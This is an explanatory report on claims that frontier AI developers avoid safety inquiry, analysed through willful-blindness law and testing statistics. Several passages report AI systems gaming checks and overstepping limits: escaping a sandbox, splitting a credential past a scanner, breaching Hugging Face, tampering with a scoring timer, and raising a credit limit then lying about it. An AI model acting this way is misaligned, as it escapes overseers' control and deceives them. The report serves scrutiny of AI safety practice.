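# Alleged avoidance of safety inquiry by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

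## What are AI developers accused of not wanting to know?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Between 2023 and 2026, former employees, journalists and plaintiffs accused several of these companies, most often OpenAI, of neglecting safety inquiry. Safety inquiry here means any step that could reveal a hazard in a model or product, such as a test, an internal investigation, an outside audit or a report from a worried employee.

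The strongest form of the accusation is that AI developers deliberately avoid learning about the dangers of their systems. A company that expects to find a danger has a reason not to look, because a documented danger can delay a release, alarm investors or be used as evidence in court. The accusation is that such a company therefore gives testers too little time, breaks up the teams responsible for finding dangers, and penalizes staff who speak up.

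According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, interpreted a company post on safety as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof, but it also bears on inquiry. If only proof of danger can stop a launch, a company that wants to launch quickly has a reason not to look for it.

The companies answer that they publish more about the dangers of their products than most industries do, and that they improve their safeguards by releasing products gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the post Brundage criticised, argues for gradual release. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden leap, but it now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It concludes that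 "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use.

OpenAI's best recent evidence for this view comes from its own internal use of a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI first gave to a limited group of staff. In one exercise, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and then posted the results to a public GitHub page. In another, it split an access credential into two fragments to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole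 sequence of actions, then restored limited access.

The case does support the claim that use reveals what tests miss. It also shows a drawback of learning that way, since outsiders had already seen and copied the model's work by the time OpenAI took down the upload. OpenAI itself acknowledges that a company learns from gradual release only if someone is watching the model and can stop it, so gradual release is a poor defence against the charge that nobody was watching.

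The claim about publication also has support. Anthropic publishes regular reports on how people misuse its models. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe the September 2026 edition, whose cases include a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. But experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the two companies also appear to be using their public warnings to seek favour and to set the terms of their own oversight. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. A good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the model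 learned in training to game the benchmark. A developer can therefore publish hundreds of pages and leave readers unable to tell whether it investigated the right risks.

### How a developer learns that a model is dangerous

Inquiry usually begins with tests before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's procedure, which concentrates on three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development.

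Every model within the framework's scope first goes through automated tests. These measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and a score set in advance serves as the warning level. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can order what it calls deep dives, which may include laboratory studies, consultations with specialists and red teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. In a filing under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI also said that it repeats red-team assessments periodically and invites outside researchers to report flaws through a bug bounty programme.

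Automated tests suit a fast release schedule, and OpenAI gives that as a reason for relying on them. Deep dives need people and time, so they depend more on how long evaluators have with a model before its release.

A developer's choice of what to test also limits what it can find. A company can investigate bioweapons thoroughly and still know little about its lonelier users. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm to a distressed teenager who confides in a chatbot falls far below that threshold, although OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms. In 2025 the company also removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies.

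After release, developers learn of problems through monitoring and complaints. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, lists automated monitoring, escalation by employees, user feedback, and notices from regulators or the press as ways the company may learn of an incident. OpenAI also monitors its own use of its models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, passes through AI reviewers and automated investigations, and ends with human responders. A later OpenAI overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, extends this layered approach from research to public release.

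Employees are another source of information. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, anyone at the company may report a suspected breach of the rules, and staff may ask for a summary of test results, subject to limits on sensitive information. Frontier developers often rely on contractors for red teaming, but California's whistleblower law protects only employees, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

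Third-party evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models or investigate incidents from outside the company, but they still need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI has committed to bringing them in when it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing and when their help is "available and feasible." A Ukrainian news site, relaying a Reuters report in *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cited trade secrets in seeking a say over what evaluators publish. Researchers objected that the information companies call secret often overlaps with the evidence of risk.

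### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's test results go first to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group reads a report on a model's capabilities and decides whether they cross a threshold. If they do, the group reviews a second report, on the model's safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protection.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. It can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster."

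The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The board may also reverse management's decisions.

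These rules require test results for every major model to reach the company's leaders before launch. Someone who claims that OpenAI's leaders did not know of a danger must therefore show where the process failed. Perhaps nobody ran the right test, or the results did not reach the leaders. If the leaders received the results and launched the model anyway, the complaint is about their decision rather than a failure to inquire.

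OpenAI's evaluations can produce unwelcome answers. In August 2026 the company found preliminary signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had by then paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. This counts against any claim that OpenAI never wants to know, but it is a single case from a time of unusual scrutiny. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's new safeguards both to Astra and to a break-in by the company's own models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

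### Published rules and promises

Outsiders mostly follow this work through two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI issued the first version of its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Both kinds of document were voluntary at first, but *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) now requires versions of them from the largest developers.

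Two sets of promises preceded the law. At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, pledged to test their models internally and externally before release and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

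### Timeline of the episodes

- November 2023: OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days.
- April 2024: OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak.
- May 2024: OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, after both of its leaders resigned.
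- May 2024: Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company.
- July 2024: The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week.
- October 2024: OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team as Brundage, who led it, left.
- October 2024: A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the death of her son.
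- March 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card for it.
- April 2025: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days with a model where it had once given them months.
- April 2025: OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.
- July 2025: xAI released Grok 4 without a system card.
- August 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI.
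- July 2026: OpenAI folded its safety work back into research and its head of safety left, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).
- July 2026: OpenAI described the sandbox escape by its long-running model.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.
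- August 2026: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it.
- October 2026: Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a say over outside evaluators' publications.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

The evidence for these entries varies greatly in quality. Company documents and admissions are the strongest, especially when they go against the company's interest. For instance, OpenAI concedes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around the controls isolating them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A company's policies are weaker evidence than its admissions. The Preparedness Framework shows what OpenAI committed to do before a launch, but other evidence is needed to establish that it did so.

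Sworn testimony comes next, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution and usually faces questions from the other side. Named witnesses outside court risk less, but readers can check what they could have seen and what interests they have. For example, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, has accused the company of putting shiny products ahead of safety. He saw firsthand how the team was treated, but he later joined Anthropic, a competitor.

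Anonymous sources may know as much as named ones, and a restrictive exit agreement is a good reason to withhold a name. But only the journalist can judge how close they were to events. Allegations in legal complaints rank last, since lawyers write them to win a case and no court has yet tested them. An internal email quoted in a complaint deserves the same weight as other company documents, though one side chose the excerpt.

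According to TNW, the Financial Times and OpenAI agree on who is now responsible for biological and cyber risks but disagree on whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists.

Much of the record concerns OpenAI. This may be partly because its conduct was worse, but it may also be because many of its current and former employees have talked. Twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. If a developer's employees stay, or leave quietly, there will be fewer public accounts of its conduct however it behaves, so the shorter record on Meta, xAI or Google DeepMind is weak evidence that those companies looked any harder for dangers.

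## When does not knowing count as willful blindness?

Ignorance is usually a defence against a charge of acting knowingly. Someone who buys a second-hand bicycle with no idea that it was stolen has not knowingly bought stolen goods. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, however, a court can treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning whether it was true. Simons (2022) lists other names for the doctrine, including willful ignorance, conscious avoidance and the "ostrich" instruction.

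Many of the accusations against AI developers are moral rather than legal. The legal doctrine of willful blindness is still useful for assessing them, because judges have spent more than a century distinguishing people who avoided knowledge from people who merely lacked it.

### The copied fryer

The leading American statement of the doctrine comes from a patent case, the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French manufacturer, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. In 1997 the appliance company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its design, but did not tell him the design was copied from SEB's.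 The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and reported that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam that month.

In a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge, but only if the defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it. SEB had sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent, which required proof that Pentalpha knew the sales infringed a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told Pentalpha that SEB had gone to court. The Court still upheld the jury's verdict against Pentalpha.

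The evidence that Pentalpha believed SEB's fryer was probably patented was circumstantial. Pentalpha had researched the market, where the fryer was selling well, and had copied its working parts, which suggests that it thought the technology valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, held American patents himself and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. Sham also didn't tell the lawyer that Pentalpha's fryer was a copy, which was the evidence that he avoided finding out about a patent. The Court could think of no reason for withholding this except to manufacture "plausible deniability" in case the company was later accused. Asked at trial whether the information would have helped the lawyer, Sham said only that patent searches are not easy and that this was why he hired lawyers to do them.

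Paying for an inquiry does not by itself rule out willful blindness. Pentalpha paid for one but was willfully blind because it withheld the fact that the investigator most needed. An AI developer could do the same by hiring outside testers and not telling them about a failure that its own staff had already seen.

The lower court had applied a looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk. The US Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and because an indifferent person makes no active effort to stay ignorant. Many complaints about AI developers describe this sort of indifference. Even if the complaints are right and the conduct is dangerous, it is not willful blindness. Although this was a civil patent case, Simons expects the Court's endorsement of the doctrine to encourage its wider use in civil and criminal law.

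### Jewell and the Model Penal Code

Many of the older cases concern drug couriers. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the defendant had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. He testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive it. Jewell's friend turned the job down because, the friend said, "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell checked the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he saw an empty space he could not explain but did not investigate it.

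The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict even if Jewell did not know about the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable, and added that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that let ignorant couriers go free.

The judges drew on the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes written by the American Law Institute. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The prosecutor need not show that the person did anything to stay ignorant. For example, a courier might think that a locked case very probably contains drugs, but have no key and no way of getting one. The courier knows about the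 drugs under the Code, but is not willfully blind under Global-Tech because the courier did nothing to avoid finding out.

The jury instruction in Jewell described a purpose to avoid the truth but did not mention high probability. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, illustrated the problem in a dissent with the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may fully intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent because he has no reason to think it contains drugs. The majority conceded in a footnote that the trial judge should have told the jury about high probability more directly. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires the jury to find both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance. The jury may not find knowledge if the defendant was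 simply negligent, careless or foolish.

In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that the Code's rule is both too narrow and too wide. It is too narrow because a courier who puts the chance of drugs at 30 or 40 percent and then refuses to look seems willfully ignorant, yet does not think drugs are highly probable. It is too wide because a courier who puts the chance at 60 percent, has no way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant would count as knowing, though he is only reckless.

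The Code's rule also covers only existing facts. According to the drafters' comment, which the Ninth Circuit quotes in Jewell, it does not apply to the results of a person's conduct, because these still lie in the future when the person acts. Whether a model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus is an existing fact that a developer can test, but no test can settle whether a customer will later use the explanation to kill people. It is therefore easier to accuse a developer of willful blindness about what a model can do, or has already done, than about what will follow from its release.

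### Recklessness and negligence

In Global-Tech, the US Supreme Court ranked willful blindness above recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it, while a negligent person should have known of such a risk but did not.

An executive who hears that a model may help criminals break into banks, and approves its release without further thought, is reckless. An executive who never considered break-ins, when any competent developer would have, is negligent. A willfully blind executive thinks it very likely that the model has this ability and acts to avoid confirming it, perhaps by cancelling a test for it.

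Accusers do not always need to prove willful blindness. A plaintiff in a negligence suit, such as a bereaved family suing a chatbot maker, can win by showing that the company should have known of the danger. Willful blindness matters most where a law requires proof that the company knew, or where the public wants to know whether a company was careless or dishonest.

### Is willful ignorance as bad as knowledge?

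Courts justify the willful blindness doctrine by claiming that a willfully ignorant wrongdoer is as blameworthy as a knowing one. *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, a 1994 paper by the philosophers Husak and Callender, proposes three conditions for willful ignorance. The person must suspect the incriminating fact and have good reason to. He must fail to use reliable, quick and ordinary means of finding out. He must also want to remain ignorant to escape blame or liability if he is caught. On this account, someone who doesn't check because he is lazy, stupid or incurious is not willfully ignorant.

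Husak and Callender argue that a person can be willfully ignorant of a fact without believing it is highly probable. In their example, a foreigner offers a tourist $100 to carry a suitcase to America and refuses to say what it contains. A tourist who agrees is clearly willfully ignorant. Suppose the foreigner instead gives suitcases to two tourists and assures them that one is empty, but won't say which. Each tourist has an even chance of carrying nothing. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each would be right to think that his own is probably harmless. Husak and Callender would still call all of them willfully ignorant, because each has good reason to be suspicious.

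AI developers are often in the same position as the three tourists. An engineer may think there is a one-in-three chance that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A company that refused to check would not meet the Global-Tech test for willful blindness, but it could be willfully ignorant on Husak and Callender's account. Sarch suggests that the degree of suspicion required may vary with the harm at stake. That seems right for AI, since a one-in-three chance of mass death certainly justifies a study, while the same chance of a clumsy translation may not.

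It is harder to say when a means of finding out is quick and ordinary enough. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formula. Each procedure by which a company could establish a fact gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

Cost can be time or computation, and the reference cost depends on the context. The company's access to the fact is the highest score among its procedures. If the reference cost is ten hours, a one-hour test with an error rate of 5 percent scores 0.95 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.86. A 1,000-hour study with the same error rate scores 0.95 ÷ 101, which is less than 0.01. Perrier suggests that courts could attribute knowledge to a company whose score passes a threshold, and that deliberately suppressing a reliable, low-cost test could be evidence of willful blindness. Someone still has to choose the threshold and the reference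 cost, so the formula cannot settle a dispute by itself. But it shows why skipping a one-hour test is harder to justify than skipping six months of laboratory work.

Most federal courts assume that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as someone who does the same thing in the same circumstances but knows the incriminating fact. Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that this is true only in some cases, and uses a duty of reasonable investigation to identify them. As Webster summarises Sarch's position in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, the ignorant person is as culpable as the knowing one if the failure to become reasonably informed was itself culpable enough. An executive who skips a short test for a lethal defect would probably be as culpable as one who knew of the defect, but an executive who declines a long study of a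 minor defect would not.

In a 1999 article on contrived ignorance, David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, distinguishes two kinds of people who avoid the truth by their character, calling them the fox and the ostrich. The fox intends to do wrong regardless and stays ignorant to have an excuse. The ostrich looks away out of weakness and might have stopped on seeing the truth. Luban judges the fox more harshly. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, cited Luban in his Global-Tech dissent, where he asked whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as guilty as one who knowingly arranges false testimony.

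The lawyer may have a respectable reason for not asking, and occasionally a developer does too. A detailed study of how a model could help make a weapon might become a guide to making it. That risk is a reason to restrict who sees the study, but rarely a reason to leave the people who approve a release uninformed.

These philosophers write about one person's ignorance of one incriminating fact. The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies organisations, where ignorance can be useful even if nobody plans a crime. Her 2012 article *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She argues that ignorance can help institutions command resources, deny liability after a crisis and keep presenting themselves as experts.

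Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed because ignorance is useful. It is broader than willful blindness because an organisation can practise it without any one person believing a danger highly probable. It fits large companies better than willful blindness does, but it is also much easier to allege. Missing a danger is nearly always convenient for a company, so convenience alone is weak evidence that the ignorance was strategic.

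### Does motive matter?

Husak and Callender require a motive of self-protection for willful blindness, but Sarch does not. Judges have split over the same point, most openly in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Border agents had found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk of a car that Carmen Heredia had borrowed from an aunt. Heredia admitted suspecting that there might be drugs in the car, because her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. But she said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over. She argued that the jury should be allowed to find her willfully blind only if she had stayed ignorant to give herself a defence.

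The majority disagreed, reasoning that the word "deliberately" already protects a driver in that position, because someone without a meaningful choice has not deliberately avoided anything.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed only with the result, answered with the example of FedEx. The company must know that some of its many parcels contain drugs, but it chooses not to open them because it wants to save time and money and avoid offending customers. Kleinfeld warned that if motive were irrelevant, FedEx would be guilty of a felony. His example is a hard case for anyone who would drop the motive requirement.

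Sarch gives an example that counts against a strict motive requirement. The chief executive of a fictional carmaker, CarCo, suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but he refuses because he wants the money to go towards the new headquarters, and he orders them never to mention the matter to him again. If he only wanted to finish the building, he would not count as willfully blind under a strict motive requirement, because he was not preparing a defence. That seems wrong, because he suspected a particular fraud, could have had it investigated, and forbade his staff to tell him about it.

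Apart from motive, the two cases differ because FedEx follows a general policy unrelated to any particular parcel, whereas the CarCo executive shut down an inquiry into something he already suspected. If a FedEx clerk saw white powder leaking from a box and a supervisor ordered it onto the van unopened, the general policy would not be an excuse. A developer resembles FedEx if it never runs a certain expensive test on any model, but it resembles CarCo if it usually runs the test and cancels it for the one model its engineers have warned about.

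It therefore makes sense to treat motive as evidence that someone deliberately avoided knowledge, not as a separate condition. Motives other than wanting a legal defence should also count, such as wanting to keep a launch on schedule.

### Who in a company has to be ignorant?

A company's engineers, executives and board may know different things, and "the company knew" can refer to any of them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe two rules that courts use. One makes a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work, and the other attributes the intent of senior officers to the company. They argue that AI agents add a difficulty because a system that chooses its own steps can obscure what the people behind it foresaw or intended.

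Perrier contrasts two doctrines for deciding what a company knows. Under the identification doctrine, a company knows what its "directing mind and will" knows. In practice that usually means its most senior people, so an engineer's knowledge is not enough. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court may add together what different employees know.

The best-known source of the collective doctrine is United States v. Bank of New England, a 1987 federal appeals court decision. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 by law, and this bank had not reported his. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew at work, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another employee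 knew a second part, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the bank's convictions, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and that the total counts as the company's knowledge.

Critics object that a court can combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty mind that no individual had. In 2010, in a case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury find fraudulent knowledge this way. Some commentators also think the bank's case was really about willful blindness, since there was evidence that its staff had ignored clear signs of a duty to report.

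The criticism is persuasive when applied to AI developers. One team may know that a chatbot encourages gloomy users to keep talking, and another may know how many of its users are teenagers. If nobody put the two facts together, the company was badly organised, and a plaintiff may well have a claim. But nobody avoided learning about the risk unless someone deliberately kept the teams apart.

The opposite case, in which staff know of a danger and the leaders arrange not to hear about it, is more troubling. The company knows of the danger under the collective doctrine, but it may count as ignorant under the identification doctrine, which gives its leaders a reason to stop asking. Sarch would instead attribute knowledge of the danger to the company if its employees culpably kept others in the company ignorant.

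Perrier cites the Delaware case *In re Caremark*, under which directors have their own duty to maintain reasonable systems for information and reporting. Directors who hear nothing because they never set up such a system may have failed in that duty even if they suspected nothing.

Accusers therefore do better to name people rather than companies. At OpenAI, for example, they can ask what the testers, the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board's safety committee each knew, and who decided what the others were told.

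### Five questions and one example

The court cases and the philosophers' arguments suggest five questions to ask about anyone accused of not wanting to know:

1. Did the person suspect the danger, how strongly, and on what evidence?
2. Was there a test, audit or report that could have settled the matter at a reasonable cost?
3. Did the person deliberately avoid it, for instance by cancelling it, narrowing it or telling staff not to report?
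4. What did the person stand to gain from not knowing?
5. Would another explanation, such as haste, cost, a reorganisation or an honest belief that there was no danger, fit the evidence as well?

To be willfully blind in the legal sense, a person must have thought the danger highly probable and avoided confirming it. Someone who had a weaker suspicion and stayed uninformed because ignorance was useful was strategically ignorant. If an innocent explanation fits the evidence equally well, the accuser has proved neither willful blindness nor strategic ignorance.

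An invented example shows how to apply the questions. A developer is five days from releasing a chatbot. During trials, two engineers notice that in very long conversations it has told users to stop taking their heart medicine. They write to the head of product, who must approve the launch, saying that the problem is probably common and a three-day test would confirm it.

In a case of avoidance, the head of product reads the note, tells a colleague that the engineers are almost certainly right, and cancels the test. She asks the engineers not to tell her anything more about it until after the launch.

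Disregard means knowing of a hazard and going ahead anyway. In a case of disregard, she lets the test run, and six in every hundred long conversations contain the dangerous advice. She reads the result and launches the product on time, unchanged.

Concealment means knowing of a hazard and keeping others from learning of it. Here the head of product has the same test result, but she cuts it from the system card and tells the board that the tests found nothing serious.

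In a case of haste, the company has cut testing for all its products from a month to a week. It drops the long-conversation test along with a dozen others, and the engineers' note goes unread in a crowded inbox, so the head of product never hears about heart medicine.

| | Avoidance | Disregard | Concealment | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Strong | She knows | She knows | None on her part |
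| Available inquiry | Three-day test | Test completed | Test completed | Three-day test |
| Deliberate avoidance | She cancels the test and silences the engineers | None | None on her part, but she keeps the board and public ignorant | None |
| Motive | To launch without a bad result on file | To launch on time | To launch on time without objections | To save time on every product |
| Another explanation | Weak, since the test would have finished before the launch | She may have thought the benefits worth the risk | Hard to find | The schedule explains it |

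Haste is the hardest of these to judge because, when repeated, it can become more serious than negligence. A company that shortens its tests once may be merely negligent. But if it has done so before five launches, and each time later discovered dangers that the missing tests would have caught, its leaders can hardly claim surprise when it happens at the sixth. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) argues that criminal law is poorly equipped to deal with people who recklessly remain ignorant, and proposes that repeated reckless ignorance can sometimes substitute for knowledge.

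A single document can also show that apparent avoidance was actually disregard. Suppose investigators find a message in which the head of product wrote, just before cancelling the test, that everyone already knew about the heart medicine. The charge that she avoided knowledge then fails because she already had it, but her conduct looks worse because she released a product she knew was giving dangerous advice. Kennedy observed in his Global-Tech dissent that the facts of willful blindness are often evidence of actual knowledge, and a jury might have concluded that she knew even without the message.

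A person cannot both know a fact and be willfully blind to it at the same time. Prosecutors may present both theories to a jury as alternatives, as the Ninth Circuit explained in Heredia, but the jury considers willful blindness only if it rejects actual knowledge. Both accusations can still be true of one company. Its engineers may know of a danger that the head of product avoids hearing about. She may also know that the chatbot gives the advice but avoid learning how often it does so or whether anyone has followed it.

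## Did shorter testing before release leave dangers unexamined?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. They were most worried about o3, a model OpenAI was about to release that reasons at length before it answers.

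Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had up to six months, although Microsoft tried a version on users in India without the approval of its joint safety board with OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one person who knew about the tests said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. Testers with only a few days would have stopped long before that. The comparison may be a little unfair to OpenAI, because the GPT-4 testers perhaps spent part of those two months working out what to test, and later testers could reuse that work.

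The sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that some evaluations used checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, since the public may get a different model from the one that passed. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

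OpenAI had also committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised material such as biology, to see how much they could help a determined criminal. These tests require custom datasets and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

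Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it documents its methods openly. The sources blamed competition. One person involved in testing o3 said of the technology that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do.

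### What METR found in 15 days

METR wrote under its own name that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced higher scores. TechCrunch later clarified that METR did not mean it had less time than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* preserves that clarification. METR's remark therefore supports the claim that testing time was short, but not that it was decreasing.

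OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) says that METR worked for 15 days and confirms that it evaluated earlier checkpoints. OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its own. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1 percent of all attempts. In one task, making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One of its tricks was to alter the timer so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

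Another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and lied to an administrator about it. OpenAI published both findings, so even a short inquiry can produce embarrassing results that the developer discloses. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But it could not be sure it would detect a model that deliberately hid its abilities, and it considered pre-release capability tests insufficient on their own.

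### How many trials does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of trials, that the trials are independent, and that testers recognise every failure they see. The chance that they see none in n trials is:

chance of missing the failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 trials on average, testers who run 500 trials have about a 61 percent chance of missing it (0.999^500). With 5,000 trials, that chance falls to about 0.7 percent. They need roughly 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

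A failure that is rare in testing can still happen often once a model is in wide use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, a failure that occurred once in 1,000 conversations would happen 500,000 times a week.

A manager who stops at 500 trials to beat a competitor will miss the failure as often as one who stops for fear of the result. A missed danger therefore does not by itself show why the manager stopped.

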